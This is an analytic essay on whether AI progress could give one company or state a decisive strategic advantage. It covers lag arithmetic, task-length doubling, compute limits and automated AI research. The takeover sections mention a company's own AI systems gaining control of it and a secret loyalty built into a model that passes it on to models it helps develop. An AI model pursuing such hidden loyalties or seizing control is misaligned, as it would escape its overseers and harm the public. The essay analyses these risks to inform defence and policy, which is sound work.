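In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts that AI progress will be gradual and spread among many projects. He still gives at least a 30% chance that one project will gain the ability to take over the world, whether or not it chooses to.

He argues from military history that, since the Industrial Revolution, a state with a 30-year technological lead over everyone else could have conquered them. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had roughly a 400-point advantage over the whole world of about 1910 on the chess rating system, where that gap means winning about 90% of the time. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead shrinks to between 3 years and about 4 months. He thinks a company could keep such a lead by hoarding its own discoveries and using everyone else's published ones. It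 would only need access to more ideas than any other single project, even if the rest of the world combined innovated faster.

Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. For that lag to equal 30 years of ordinary progress, technology would have to advance 51 to 90 times as fast as it did in the industrial era, which is near the top of Kokotajlo's range. The analogy is also weak in one respect, because Germany's advantage over the armies of 1910 lay in aircraft, tanks and trained crews that already existed. A company with a better model would have designs at most. It would still have to build the weapons, and production may not speed up nearly as much as research.

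Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a more serious mistake by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. By analogy, if two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, which represents public research, the gap in seconds shrinks.

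Suppose, for example, that everyone can use 90 new public ideas a year, the leader adds 10 secret ones of its own, the follower adds 9, and the leader is 300 ideas ahead. The follower gains 99 ideas a year, so it is about three years behind. If all three rates then rise tenfold, a year later the leader is 310 ideas ahead, but the follower gains 990 a year, so it is less than four months behind. Keeping a three-year lead while progress is ten times faster would be about as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

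Followers benefit from the leaders' progress only while knowledge keeps spreading to them. Much of it now spreads through published methods and open-weight models, which depend on decisions by a few companies and governments. If the leaders stopped publishing and China stopped its companies from releasing weights, the followers would have to rely more on their own research, for which they have fewer resources than the leaders. Kokotajlo still thinks that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a period of accelerating AI progress would probably be able to gain a decisive advantage.

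A general system can also produce narrow ones on demand. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber nine weeks after Astra. A leader with a better general-purpose model may be able to match its followers' systems in several fields at once. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. That is a harder problem for followers than any particular weapon, because a country can build narrow defences only against threats it has thought of.

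Being able to run more copies of a model is an advantage even when rivals have an equally good one. A state with ten of the 64-processor clusters that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 has 640 processors. A company that used 100,000 processors to run the same model could run roughly 156 times as many copies. How much the extra copies helped would depend on the task. If research output rose with the square root of the number of copies, because copies often duplicated each other's work, the company would get about 12 times as much done. Extra copies would help more with searching code for flaws or watching thousands of networks for an opening, because that work is easy to divide.

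Many states that are behind in AI don't fully control the narrow systems they have, as American allies found when they lost access to Mythos in June 2026. A state that counts such a system among its defences should probably plan to do without it in any dispute with the supplier's government.

Even a state that owns everything it uses can be strong in one field and helpless in another. A reader of Kokotajlo's review distinguished a "broad" decisive advantage, which is superiority across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, which is an overwhelming lead in a single important capability. A near-frontier narrow system protects a follower from a tall advantage in that system's field, but it helps much less against a broad advantage, because the leader can use its superiority in other fields. A country with superb cyber defences might still give in if the leader could jam its drones, buy up its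 suppliers and outbid it for chips.

Both cases are partly right because they concern different aims. A country needs much less strength to deter conquest than to protect itself from every kind of pressure. Full protection takes strength in every field, which narrow systems won't provide for most countries.

### Taking over a state from inside

A small group might also use AI to take over its own country. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that smaller entities such as companies could. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company taking over the US government, not going to war with it. The company would use AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some illegal methods, most likely after its own AI systems had gained control of it.

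*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how people could use AI to seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and their refusal has stopped some attempts. AI that can do their work removes this check. The paper describes three dangers. A head of state or company could insist on AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to the models it helped to develop. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's, and use them to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons.

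The spread of narrow systems among countries does nothing to prevent a group from seizing power within its own country. It may even make this easier, because drones that navigate to their targets themselves can replace soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Wider access within each country would help. If the legislature, the courts, several agencies and the press all have models close to the best, they have a better chance of noticing a plot and less reason to depend on the plotters for advice. A restricted-access programme may be a sensible way to keep exploits from criminals, but it has the opposite effect on this risk because it leaves a few people with tools that nobody outside the programme can match.

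A group that captured the leading state would also inherit its army, its chips and its alliances. Other countries would still face a state that could turn its lead in AI into dominance, but its behaviour would be harder to predict.

### What a lag of a few months is worth

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task a model can complete half the time, where the length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Amadori and colleagues, writing in 2025, cite its estimate that this length was doubling every seven months. In 2026 both AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. The leader's advantage over a follower is then

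advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

which gives the following results for the measured lags of 4 to 7 months:

| Task length doubles every | Advantage with a 4-month lag | Advantage with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

Suppose the leader's model can do a job that takes a person 24 hours. If the length of job that models can do doubles every four months, the follower's model can do jobs of about 7 to 12 hours. That is a disadvantage, but a good harness can often split the 24-hour job into two or three parts. If the length doubled every month, the follower's model could do only jobs of 11 to 90 minutes. Splitting the job into pieces that short, and getting every piece right, would be much harder.

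The bottom row assumes that the lag stays the same in months while progress speeds up, and Kokotajlo's correction shows why it might not. If the follower benefits equally from the faster progress, a lag of 4 to 7 months shrinks to between 1 and 1.75 months, and the advantage stays at 2 to 3.4 times. The advantage grows to the large numbers in that row only if catching up still takes as long as it does now. Parts of it might, because a follower has to buy processors, build data centres for them and wait for training to finish. If task length doubles every month, a three-month training run alone puts the follower a factor of 8 behind.

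The measured lags also start from a model's release, but its developer has the model earlier. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, for example, came from a model that the public could not use. If the leader has a model for three months before release, the true lag is 7 to 10 months, and the advantage at the four-month rate is 3.4- to 5.7-fold.

Task length leaves out much of what decides a conflict. A model that can do tasks 3.4 times as long isn't 3.4 times as powerful overall, and the extra length doesn't help if the important tasks are all short. Task length is measured at a 50% success rate, while many military jobs need a much higher one. The tasks tested are mostly software work that a machine can score, with no opponent interfering. The measure also leaves out how many copies an actor can run, how fast they work, what they cost, and whether the actor has drones. The table is best read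 as a warning that a follower's position depends heavily on the pace of progress.

### Automated AI research

The ability to improve AI is one narrow capability that could change that pace, because each improvement might make the next one come sooner. The first premise of the dominance doctrine is based on this loop.

Using AI to improve AI makes progress accelerate only if better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete first doubles in four months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 18 months, and the pace reaches one doubling a month after about 15. If every doubling takes four months, ten take 40 months. If each takes 20% longer than the last because the easy ideas have run out, ten take more than eight and a half years. AI does a great deal of useful research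 in all three cases, so evidence that it is helping doesn't show which case is happening.

The developers report that AI is doing a rapidly growing share of their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise the work and the figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In the same month OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies are describing their own products, and both have investors who would welcome news that AI has begun to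 speed up its own development.

The share of work that AI leads overstates the effect on speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, and a four-month doubling would fall to about three months. To bring it down to one month, AI would have to eliminate three-quarters of the time. The actual speedup would be smaller than this 26% saving, because Claude does not work instantly and somebody has to check what it produces.

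In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. On this finding, the acceleration would fade if companies stopped adding people, money and processors. This is the most relevant evidence against the leader rapidly pulling away in the near future. But it describes the systems of 2026 and could soon be out of date, given a share that rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

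Computing power may limit the loop even after AI replaces the researchers. Many ideas for improving a model fail in practice, so they have to be tested in training runs, and a cleverer researcher can't make a given run finish sooner on the same chips. If waiting for experiments takes up half the time and AI can't shorten it, the doubling time can't fall below two months. At that limit, a lag of 4 to 7 months would be worth a factor of 4 to 11. AI could get around part of this limit by choosing better experiments or designing better chips. Amadori and colleagues mention chip design, but new chips still need factories, which take years to build.

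The dominance doctrine's claim that even a small lead then keeps growing confuses a lead in ability with a lead in time, as Kokotajlo's first argument did. If two identical projects had the same automated researchers, the gap in their abilities would grow while they stayed the same number of months apart, and shared discoveries would bring them closer in time. The gap in months would grow if the leader had more chips, better researchers to begin with, or discoveries it kept to itself, and the current leaders have all three.

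Secrecy is the easiest of these for a leader to increase. A company that sells access to its best model gives followers a chance to distil it and lets everyone see roughly how far ahead the company is. A model built to do AI research could be valuable to the company even if no outside customer ever used it. Followers could not download the model or learn from its answers, and they might not find out how good it was until the company released something the model had helped to build.
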